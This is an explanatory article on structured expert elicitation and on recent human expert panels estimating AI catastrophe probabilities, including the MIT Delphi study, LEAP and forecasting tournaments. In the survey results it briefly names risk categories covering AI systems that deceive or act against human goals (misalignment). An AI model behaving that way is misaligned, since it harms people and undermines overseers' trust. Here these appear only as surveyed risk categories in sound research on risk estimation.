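# Expert Elicitation of AI Risk Levels, and the Difference Between Real and Simulated Expert Panels

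## What is structured expert elicitation, and how is it carried out?

Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining and combining experts' judgements, with their uncertainty, about quantities that nobody can measure directly. Regulators, engineers and ecologists use it when they need a number for a decision and the data to calculate it do not exist. The method grew out of the decision theory of the early 1950s, according to a US Environmental Protection Agency white paper (EPA, 2013), and government bodies have since used it to study air pollution, sea-level rise, nuclear accidents and the burial of radioactive waste. Its use for harms from artificial intelligence (AI) is more recent. There, experts are usually asked to judge a risk level, meaning how likely and how severe a harm is, which they may give as a probability or as a category such as low, high or catastrophic.

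### Why AI harms call for judgement

People usually estimate a probability by counting past events. A motor insurer, for example, can use decades of claims to work out how often drivers of a given age crash. Most AI harms have no comparable record, and some of the outcomes that worry people most have never happened. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explained that they asked experts because there are few data on actual harm that anyone can link directly to AI systems. They also pointed out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the rate. But that limit comes mostly from years in which attackers had little help from AI, and the question is usually what happens once they have a lot of it.

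The technology also changes faster than a record can build up, because a year of incident reports describes that year's systems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found that the standard frameworks for cybersecurity risk assume human attackers with fairly stable habits and have no good way to handle rapid improvement in an attacker's tools.

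Reactor engineers have few past accidents to learn from, so they break an accident into smaller events, such as a pump failing or a valve sticking, estimate a probability for each and multiply them. This method assumes that they can list in advance the ways the plant might fail. General-purpose AI systems operate in open-ended settings, and Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption a poor fit for them without substantial adaptation. For catastrophic scenarios, experts disagree about both the sequence of events and the probabilities.

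Structured elicitation doesn't guarantee a good estimate. In 2003 comments quoted by EPA, the American Bar Association objected that building a probability distribution from experts' guesses risks a "false sense of precision" when the science is too uncertain to support one. The usual reply is that assessments involve judgement anyway, since an analyst who picks a single "best" value from the literature is also making a judgement, and hides the uncertainty as well. This reply is persuasive as long as the organisers publish the uncertainty along with the number. It is weaker when the experts disagree about how the harm would occur, because a probability attached to a vaguely described scenario looks more exact than it is.

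### What sets elicitation apart

An expert elicitation aims to estimate a quantity, whereas an opinion poll measures what a population believes. A pollster therefore wants a large, representative sample, and counts a respondent who has thought about the question for ten seconds as much as one who has studied it for years. The organisers of an elicitation convene a small group, make sure its members understand the question, and ask them to explain their numbers. The distinction is not perfectly clear. *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) document written for the agency's staff, states that the ultimate objective is to represent "the center, body, and range" of the technical community's views, which sounds rather like polling. But the panel members arrive at this picture by weighing evidence and challenging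 each other's reasoning, rather than by counting how many people hold each view.

A forecast of next month's inflation can soon be scored against the true figure. Elicited judgements can be forecasts too, but many concern things that will stay unknown for decades or forever. Practitioners ask only that the answer be verifiable in principle. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) lists this as one of three features of a structured protocol. Such a protocol also draws on more than one eminent person and avoids unstructured round-table discussion.

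Experts also make informal statements, as when a well-known researcher tells an interviewer that the chance of disaster is 10%. The view may be sincere and well informed, but the listener does not know what counts as disaster, by what date, how sure the researcher is of the 10%, or whether a different wording would have drawn a different answer. EPA does not count even a meeting of a scientific advisory board as expert elicitation, because the board's members do not generally follow a formal protocol against bias.

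EPA also leaves values out of elicitation. Experts can estimate how many people a pollutant will kill, while officials who answer to the public should decide how many deaths are too many. This matters for AI because the risk categories in use tend to mix factual estimates with value judgments. A panel of specialists can estimate how many people an attack would kill, but their expertise gives them no special standing to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

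A human panel is a set of identified or identifiable people who answered the questions themselves. A simulated panel is one whose answers come from a program, and there are two kinds. In a randomly generated panel, the program draws the answers from probabilities that its author chose. In a language-model panel, a language model writes the answers, usually after a prompt to play several experts, each with a persona (a description of an imaginary expert). The procedures below were all designed for human panels.

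### One expert's doubt and several experts' disagreement

Published risk figures often come with a range, which may show how unsure each expert is or how much the experts disagree.

Suppose three experts estimate the same percentage. On a hesitant panel, each gives a best guess of 20% and says the truth could be anywhere from 5% to 35%. On a divided panel, the best guesses are 5%, 20% and 35%, and each expert is sure of being within one percentage point of the truth. A report could summarize either panel as "20% (range 5–35%)", even though the hesitant experts agree that nobody knows the answer, while at least two of the divided experts must be wrong. A decision-maker might pay for more research if the panel is hesitant, but if it is divided, it would make sense to find out first what the experts disagree about.

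If the organisers ask only for best guesses, the three experts on the hesitant panel each answer 20%, and the organisers have no record of their doubt. Hanea and colleagues therefore recommend asking each expert for a whole distribution (how probable the expert finds each possible value), though this takes more work than collecting single numbers and treating their scatter as the uncertainty.

EPA's study of fine-particle pollution reported both how uncertain each expert was and how much the experts disagreed. Twelve experts judged how strongly such particles affect death rates, and EPA used each expert's judgement to calculate how many premature deaths a new air-quality standard would prevent in 2020. The resulting chart has a separate bar for each expert, with that person's 90% interval. The central estimates range from about 1,200 to about 12,700 deaths prevented, and some experts were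 far less sure than others. The chart also includes two estimates taken directly from epidemiological data for comparison.

Argument may not resolve such differences between experts. In the theory behind the method, a probability is one person's degree of belief, and Cooke and Goossens (1999) point out in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* that no rational mechanism forces two people to hold the same one. Beliefs converge when observations come in. There are no observations of AI harms that have never occurred, so experts may disagree widely about them for a long time without anyone being unreasonable.

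### From the question to the first estimate

Three procedures come up repeatedly. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and Nicholas Rescher developed the Delphi method in the 1950s at RAND, an American defence research organisation, to forecast how technology would affect warfare. Researchers at MIT have since used it on AI harms. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) began with requests from the Australian government for better biosecurity decisions. The statistician Anthony O'Hagan and colleagues developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. All three procedures start by having experts answer privately, but their later steps differ.

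| Step | Delphi, classic form | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | Private, often a single number | Private, with bounds and a best guess | Private, towards a full distribution |
| What experts see next | An anonymous summary of answers and reasons | Every estimate under a codename, plus the group average | Feedback on the group's judgements |
| Contact | Written, through the organiser | Discussion with a facilitator, in person or remote | Discussion with a facilitator |
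| Final answers | More private rounds until a stopping rule applies | One more private estimate | One distribution that the group agrees on |
| Combination | The organiser summarises, often by mean or median | The analyst averages | The experts settle it, with an average as the fallback |

Much of the work in structured expert elicitation, including defining the quantity to be estimated, comes before any expert gives a number. Cooke and Goossens distinguish uncertainty, which observation removes, from ambiguity, which only clearer language removes. If a question is ambiguous, experts who agree about the world will still give different answers, and the organisers will mistake this for scientific disagreement.

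A question passes the standard check, called the clairvoyance test, if an all-knowing being could answer it without asking what it means. EPA gives the example of a homeowner who wants to know the average concentration of lead in the surface soil at home. The clairvoyant would first need to know whether "at home" means within the legal boundaries of the property and how deep "surface" goes. They eventually settle on the average concentration in the top two inches of soil, excluding paved areas, in milligrams per kilogram of soil at today's moisture.

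"How high is the risk of AI-enabled fraud?" fails this test. A better question might be "Of the companies with 50 to 250 employees on the French register on 1 January 2027, what percentage will receive, during 2027, at least one telephone call in which a fraudster uses AI to imitate a colleague's voice?" Even then, the clairvoyant would probably need to know whether voicemail counts. Questions have to be this narrow to be answerable, so a full assessment needs many of them. Murray and colleagues, for instance, split the risk of AI-assisted cyberattack into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.

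**Choosing and briefing the experts.** Hemming, Burgman and colleagues report in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that age, publications, memberships and peer recommendations help in finding candidates but are very poor guides to who will judge well. The best guide is a person's record on closely related questions, which organisers rarely have. They advise organisers to require that experts understand the questions, and then to look for variety in background and specialism.

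The briefing explains the purpose of the elicitation and the wording of the questions, and gives experts some practice at expressing uncertainty as numbers. Experts also learn how the organisers will use and protect their answers. In IDEA, they sign a consent form and work under codenames. The published table may therefore omit names, but each row comes from a real person whose identity the coordinator knows.

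The protocols differ over how much evidence to hand out at this point. EPA's minimum definition of an elicitation includes summarising the relevant evidence and sharing it with the experts. Hemming and colleagues prefer to hold back background material until after the first answers because they are concerned about anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to whatever number a person saw first, even an irrelevant one. An expert who has not read the latest incident data may be uninformed, but ten experts who have just read the same report may all repeat its headline figure. For AI, anchoring seems the more serious danger, since most candidates for a panel will already have seen the field's handful of widely quoted probabilities.

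Each expert then gives a private estimate, with written reasons. In IDEA, experts may consult any source and talk to anyone except the other panellists. This separation is meant to prevent junior people from deferring to a senior or loud colleague, and to prevent groupthink, where a group talks itself into agreement. The written reasons later help explain why two estimates differ by, say, a factor of ten.

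How the organisers phrase the request also affects the answer. Classic Delphi panellists often gave one number each, and Cooke and Goossens object that such an answer carries no indication of uncertainty, in just the situations where uncertainty is large. They leave it a place "in the realm of the quick and dirty". IDEA has a four-part question for quantities and percentages:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest the value could be?
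2. Realistically, what is the highest?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

The parts come in this order because someone who names a best guess first tends to anchor on it and then add a little on each side. Starting with the extremes makes the expert think about how the value could turn out very low or very high. The fourth part is meant to counter overconfidence, the habit of giving ranges that are too narrow. It also lets the organisers check the expert's ranges if the true values ever become known. Of ten ranges to which an expert gives 70% confidence, about seven should contain the true value. This agreement between stated probabilities and how often things turn out true is called calibration.

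### Rescaling an answer: a worked example

Take the question about voice-imitation calls, and suppose that an expert answers: lowest 10%, highest 30%, best guess 15%, confidence 60%. A colleague has given a range with 80% confidence. The two ranges are not comparable as they stand, so the analyst stretches or shrinks all of them to one common level, usually 80% or 90%. With *L*, *U* and *B* for the lowest value, the highest value and the best guess, *C* for the expert's confidence and *S* for the common level, the formulas in Hemming and colleagues' guide are

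lower bound = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × (*S*/*C*)

upper bound = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × (*S*/*C*)

At a common level of 90%, the factor *S*/*C* is 90/60, or 1.5. The lower bound becomes 15 − 5 × 1.5 = 7.5%, and the upper bound becomes 15 + 15 × 1.5 = 37.5%. The best guess stays at 15%.

The 7.5% and 37.5% bounds were calculated, not given by the expert, on the assumption that the distance from the best guess to each bound grows in direct proportion to confidence. At 100% confidence, the same assumption gives bounds of 6.7% and 40%. This seems odd, because an expert who was only 60% sure of the original range would then be completely certain of one that is not much wider. Most people's uncertainty has longer tails than that. If the expert's beliefs followed a bell curve that was wider above the best guess than below it, the original distances would be multiplied by about 1.95 instead of 1.5, and the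 90% range would run from roughly 5% to 44%.

Rescaling can also distort small percentages. If an expert gives a lowest value of 1%, a best guess of 5% and a highest value of 20%, with 50% confidence, the rescaled lower bound is −2.2%, which the analyst cuts off at zero. The chart then appears to show that the expert thinks zero is realistic, although the expert had said that anything under 1% was unrealistic.

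Hemming and colleagues defend the simple formula because it is mainly meant to give the panel comparable estimates to discuss. In their experience, fitting proper distributions makes little difference to the graphs or the discussion, and experts who dislike their rescaled range can change it in the next round. This defence seems fair for a discussion aid, but it is weaker if someone publishes the rescaled bounds as what the experts believe about a catastrophe, where the tails matter most. Organisers ask for a confidence level even though they later override it, and the guide supports this by citing experiments by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues in which people were less overconfident when they had to state one.

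Many of the most discussed AI questions cannot take this form. "Will an AI-assisted attack kill more than a million people before 2040?" concerns a single event, which will happen or won't. For such questions IDEA drops the fourth part, because it would ask experts how confident they are in a degree of belief, which they find very hard to interpret. They give only a lowest probability, a highest probability and a best guess. Hanea and colleagues recommend asking for the bounds because doing so may improve the best guess, an intuition they call sensible but insufficiently tested. They then recommend using only the best guess in later calculations. Within ordinary probability theory, one person's range for a one-off event, such as "between 2% and 10%", has no clear meaning.

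### Sharing, revising and combining

After the experts give their first answers, the organisers share them with the panel, whose members may meet as a group or work separately. In classic Delphi, panellists see an anonymous summary of the answers with reasons and never argue face to face, so rank and personality have little influence. However, misunderstandings can persist for several rounds. IDEA and SHELF therefore add a discussion, with a facilitator who has to keep confident experts from dominating. A good facilitator picks contrasting estimates and asks what could make the value that high or that low.

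In an example from the IDEA guide, a panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, on one reef of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, every expert but one put it at 0.50 or below, but the remaining expert's figure was so large that it raised the group's mean to 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14. Hemming and colleagues advise against deleting an outlier at the start unless the value is plainly impossible, even though doing so here would have given a reasonable answer sooner. The expert who gave it may know something the others don't, and the analysts can find out by asking.

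IDEA and SHELF differ mainly in what happens next. In IDEA, the experts give private estimates again, so nobody has to concede anything in public and the organisers can compare each person's two answers. In SHELF, the group tries to agree on one distribution. Agreement gives the decision-maker a single reasoned statement that the experts jointly support, but seeking it brings back some of the social pressure that the private first round kept out. Because the experts give no individual final answers, nobody can check whether the discussion improved their individual judgements or only made them more similar.

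Delphi and IDEA combine the experts' judgements with a formula, called a pooling rule. IDEA's usual rule is to average the lower bounds, the best guesses and the upper bounds separately. This is easy to explain, but it can hide disagreement. For the hesitant panel described earlier, it gives a best guess of 20% and a range of 5% to 35%, which is right. For the divided panel, the lower bounds of 4%, 19% and 34% average 19%, and the upper bounds average 21%, so three experts who contradict each other look like a group that is nearly certain of 20%. Hemming and colleagues tell organisers to publish the individual second-round estimates beside the average, and this example is a good reason to do so. They also acknowledge large studies in which averaging bounds did worse than fitting a distribution to each expert's answers and combining the distributions. Cooke's classical model skips the discussion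 and gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the IDEA protocol on questions in natural resource management in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. Pooled judgements were almost always better than those of individuals, and the discussion round improved both. For SHELF, Hanea and colleagues could cite only one study of accuracy, in which the group distribution from three experts was better than their separate first estimates. They knew of no experiment large enough to rank the protocols, and they add that much of the advice on training and facilitation comes from good practice and has never been properly tested. So there is decent evidence for asking several people, keeping their first answers independent and letting them revise, but beyond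 that the choice between procedures depends a good deal on budget and habit.

All of this evidence also comes from questions with known answers. Nobody has shown that a panel that accurately answers questions about starfish will be accurate about an unprecedented event, and it is hard to see how anyone could show this.

### What it costs

The classic example of a full-scale exercise is NUREG-1150, the NRC's study of severe accidents at American nuclear power plants, published in final form in 1990. Reactor analysts had used expert judgement before, notably in a large risk study of 1975, but without such a deliberate procedure. For NUREG-1150, the NRC asked panels of experts how often components fail, how operators might recover, how an accident would progress and what radioactive material would escape. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) sets out the principles of choosing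 experts for diversity of opinion, training them against known biases, and documenting everything clearly and completely. The process was slow and expensive, but the project's staff judged the results very useful. They also thought they had selected experts, trained them and combined their answers better than in an earlier draft.

The Dutch environmental assessment agency, PBL, warns that a formal elicitation can easily take months or years. It says the choice between formal and informal methods depends on how many resources one will spend to get results that others can inspect and defend. EPA had to leave out steps to finish a pilot of its particle study within a year: it held no workshops before or after the interviews and took its experts from two existing panels. For the full study, it restored the workshops and found experts through peer nominations. IDEA is designed to need fewer resources.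 Preparation takes two weeks to four months, and one group then takes two to six weeks to answer 20 or 30 questions, possibly all by email.

Even an expensive elicitation has limits. According to the NRC guidance, elicitation "does not necessarily create knowledge"; it evaluates and integrates what people already know. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* similarly warns against treating the method as a low-cost alternative to doing the science.

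Experts may be the scarcest resource in eliciting estimates of AI risk. Someone who estimates how much a language model would help a would-be poisoner should understand both language models and toxicology, and few people do. Murray and colleagues say this shortage is why they are exploring language models as estimators, after checking the models' answers against those of human experts.

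## What have expert panels said about AI harms?

Between September 2025 and June 2026, two large human panels estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The median expert on one panel answered 0.3%, while the average answer on the other was 21.5% for a single category of AI risk. The organisers defined catastrophe, recruited participants and summarised the answers in different ways, so neither figure is very informative without the question that was asked.

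### The MIT Delphi study

The higher figure comes from a Delphi study led by MIT researchers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 AI risks. The experts first answered in September 2025, then saw the panel's answers and could revise their own in October and again in November. In total, 214 experts completed all three rounds.

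Panelists needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. About 45% worked at universities, and nine worked at companies that build the most advanced AI. MIT's summary for general readers, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also mentions policymakers from national governments and specialists at the Korean and UK AI Safety Institutes. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence the analysis or the results.

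The 24 risks came from an earlier MIT project that had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. They range from toxic content and loss of privacy to weapons and AI systems that act against human goals. Each expert rated only the risks in areas they had named as their expertise, so each figure comes from a different part of the panel.

For each risk, each expert spread 100 points over five levels of severity: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Putting 40 points on severe meant a 40% chance that the harm over the next five years would reach that level. One expert on discrimination, for example, put 70 points on substantial and 30 on severe.

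Everyone did this twice, once for each of two scenarios. The "business as usual" scenario assumed that organisations and governments would take no additional measures against AI risks. The "pragmatic mitigations" scenario assumed that they would make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short because a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, might have anchored the answers. They accept that different experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

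Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the panel's ratings and the written reasons behind them, with names removed. In the third round, some of this feedback began with a language model's summary of the comments, followed by the full comments. This was still a human panel, because people gave every rating, but the summaries could have affected which arguments busy experts noticed.

### What the panel answered

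Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
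| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm results from misuse, accident or an AI system with the wrong goals. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to attack others. "Competitive dynamics" covers companies or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems as a result.

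The table ranks risks by their average over all five severity levels, and the top five differ by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. Ranking by chance of catastrophe would change the list. AI misalignment (systems that conflict with human goals or values) isn't in the top five, but the experts put its chance of catastrophe at about 17% under business as usual, well above that of false information.

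With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. Most of the biggest falls were in risks that had started highest. Saeri and colleagues can't tell whether the experts thought these risks were easier to reduce, thought that work on them had already begun, or had more room to lower their estimates.

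Environmental harm is a surprising member of that group because, at 12%, it ranks above misalignment, which fell to 9%. But the specialists who rated environmental harm were largely not the people who rated misalignment, so the ranking compares groups of experts as well as risks. All 272 experts could also pick up to three top concerns from the full list of risks. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns and twentieth by severity.

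The experts also judged who is exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. They rated AI users and the general public as most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so more data wouldn't settle it.

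The 21.5% is the mean of the probabilities that individual experts gave, not the share of experts who expect a catastrophe. The two are easy to confuse because a note on MIT's *Severity & Concern* page describes the bars as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic", although the experts spread points across the levels and did not choose one.

The 95% interval shows only how much the average might have changed with another set of similar experts. Saeri and colleagues calculated it by bootstrapping, which means resampling the panel's answers many times and recording how much the mean changes. The interval does not measure how unsure each expert was, and if people who worry about AI were more likely to join the panel, the whole interval is too high.

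### What counted as catastrophic

The severity scale covered ten areas of harm, including infrastructure, the environment, human rights and privacy. Three of them show how it worked:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
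| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Harm in one area was enough. An expert could therefore give 20% to catastrophe without expecting anyone to die.

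The financial column has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Catastrophic losses originally began at $10 billion, but six experts who tested the survey while thinking aloud considered this too low. Some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, so under the old threshold they would have counted as catastrophic even if nothing changed. Other work on global catastrophes also tends to start at $100 billion or more. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the "severe" level as it was. They didn't add a sixth level to fill the gap because it would have made the survey more tiring.

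The new threshold may not have solved the problem. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described a catastrophic outcome as "an event" with harm on this scale, but the experts were judging harm over five years, and the scale does not rule out adding up many small losses. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five such years would total more than $100 billion, even without a single catastrophic event. AI is responsible for only part of those losses, but an expert who counted this way could reasonably give fraud a high chance of "catastrophic" harm.

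The areas of harm are also hard to compare. If a million deaths are as bad as a loss of $100 billion, then one death is equivalent to a loss of $100,000, yet US agencies value a life saved at millions of dollars. Saeri and colleagues make a similar point about politics, noting that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They think fixing the scale would take a separate Delphi study. They also left their results on the welfare of AI systems out of the main charts because none of the ten areas covered harm to an AI, and they warn that the low ratings don't mean the subject is unimportant.

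One panellist raised the more basic question of whether to count all the harm that involves AI or only the extra harm compared with a world without it. The panellist's example was a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that these patients would never get, it isn't clear how many of the deaths to attribute to the formula. The clairvoyant of the previous section would have had to ask which harm to count before answering.

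### Why the 18 figures cannot be added up

Eighteen risks at 10% each would add up to 180%, which is not a probability. A more careful reader might instead assume that the risks are independent and calculate the chance that at least one catastrophe occurs:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

That gives 85%, but the assumption of independence is wrong. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so a single attack would make both forecasts come true. Other risks cause one another. MIT's Sloan business school describes competitive dynamics as a condition that can intensify other risks rather than as a single harmful use of AI.

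If the risks overlapped so completely that catastrophes always happened together, the chance of at least one would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The panel's answers are therefore compatible with a combined probability anywhere from 21.5% to near certainty. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about this probability, and they warn readers not to infer that the experts think it is high.

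They argue that many risk-management frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. That argument applies only if the 10% estimate is roughly accurate. In a footnote, they describe their figures as summaries of belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and add that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. The count of 18 could therefore easily change, but the case for stronger safeguards may well still hold, since 5% or 2% would also be alarming.

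### AI-enabled biological risk

A narrower question leaves experts less room to interpret it differently. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their estimates would change if language models could do certain things.

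The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers solving problems in laboratory experiments. The forecasters gave similar answers. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, the experts' median was 1.25%. With those same abilities, it fell to 0.4% if developers kept their best models closed and hard to trick, and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

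Most participants in a Forecasting Research Institute study published in July 2025 expected AI to reach the virologists' level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025.

It is tempting to conclude that the experts' estimate is now 1.5%. The arithmetic shows why the two numbers were so far apart to begin with. For a person who believes both, the overall risk has to be at least the chance of the condition multiplied by the risk if it holds. If *p* is the chance that AI passes the test in time, then

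0.3% ≥ *p* × 1.5%, so *p* ≤ 20%

The lower figure made sense only for an expert who thought the capability was unlikely to arrive soon, though group medians don't have to follow this rule exactly. Now that the capability has arrived, that expert should move towards 1.5%, unless the speed of its arrival changes their view of the test. They might decide that matching virologists on written questions was easier than expected, and so is a weaker sign of danger. The only way to find out whether the experts' views have changed in this way is to ask them again.

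### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about once a month. The panel has 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). About half of the total variation in their forecasts comes from individuals' own uncertainty, and about half from disagreement between individuals. LEAP also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people whose predictions in forecasting tournaments have been unusually accurate.

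The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the ninth wave of questions, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

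Another question concerned a far more severe outcome, a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the human panel's overall figures. The institute also asked for forecasts under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

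| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's headline ratio, that rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely, holds for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the harm would kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to force governments to act first.

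Experts gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models, and the question covered only initial releases. That narrow wording lets the institute score the forecast.

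LEAP's next wave covered the benefits of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts predict that tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria will kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. Rapid progress is also the scenario with the higher risk of catastrophe.

Other recent surveys recorded experts' concerns and policy preferences rather than their estimates of risk. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed about 350 experts in 2026 and lists disruption of the labour market, democratic backsliding and AI companies' power over their regulators among their main concerns. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey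 favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This preference doesn't show how high they think the risk is, since a researcher could want a slowdown at a 1% risk of catastrophe or oppose one at 20%.

### Domain experts and superforecasters

In 2022, the institute brought specialists and superforecasters together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see whether they could change each other's minds. It ran from June to October and had 169 participants. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who worked on the tournament, says it defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. LEAP later used much the same threshold.

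*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median domain expert ultimately gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project, focused on AI, whose organisers picked 22 participants for their disagreement about it. The worried group, made up of domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Because the participants were selected this way, the gap is weak evidence of how much domain experts and superforecasters typically differ.

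Either group could be biased. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying it, which would raise the experts' estimates. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next few years, where it is usually right to assume that nothing dramatic will happen, and that habit could lead them to misjudge a new technology.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be scored by 2025. Superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, while domain experts had given it 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average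 probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and domain experts 24.6%.

Across all the scored questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both had been too optimistic about climate technology, for instance. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. Most importantly, the correlations between participants' accuracy and their views of long-term risk were all close to zero.

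The experts' forecasts of how fast AI improves therefore deserve some extra trust. That gives little reason to trust their estimate of extinction risk, because someone can correctly predict how AI will do in a mathematics contest and still misjudge whether better mathematical ability will lead to deaths.

The gap is also smaller on more concrete questions. Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers about epidemics in 2028, and the superforecasters were more pessimistic about the harm event by 2050. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about whether serious harm could escalate into the death of a large share of humanity, which is also the question with the least evidence.

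### Why the numbers differ

| Panel and date | Harm | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, June–October 2022 | At least 10% of people die, any cause | By 2100 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 9% (medians) |
| Biological risk study, published July 2025 | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | The year 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists (expert medians) |
| MIT Delphi, September–November 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion of losses or comparable harm from dangerous capabilities | Five years | 21.5%, or 12% with mitigations (means) |
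| LEAP, May–June 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage from AI | By the end of 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% (medians) |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | Over 10% of people die because of AI | By 2030 | Experts 0.3% (median) |

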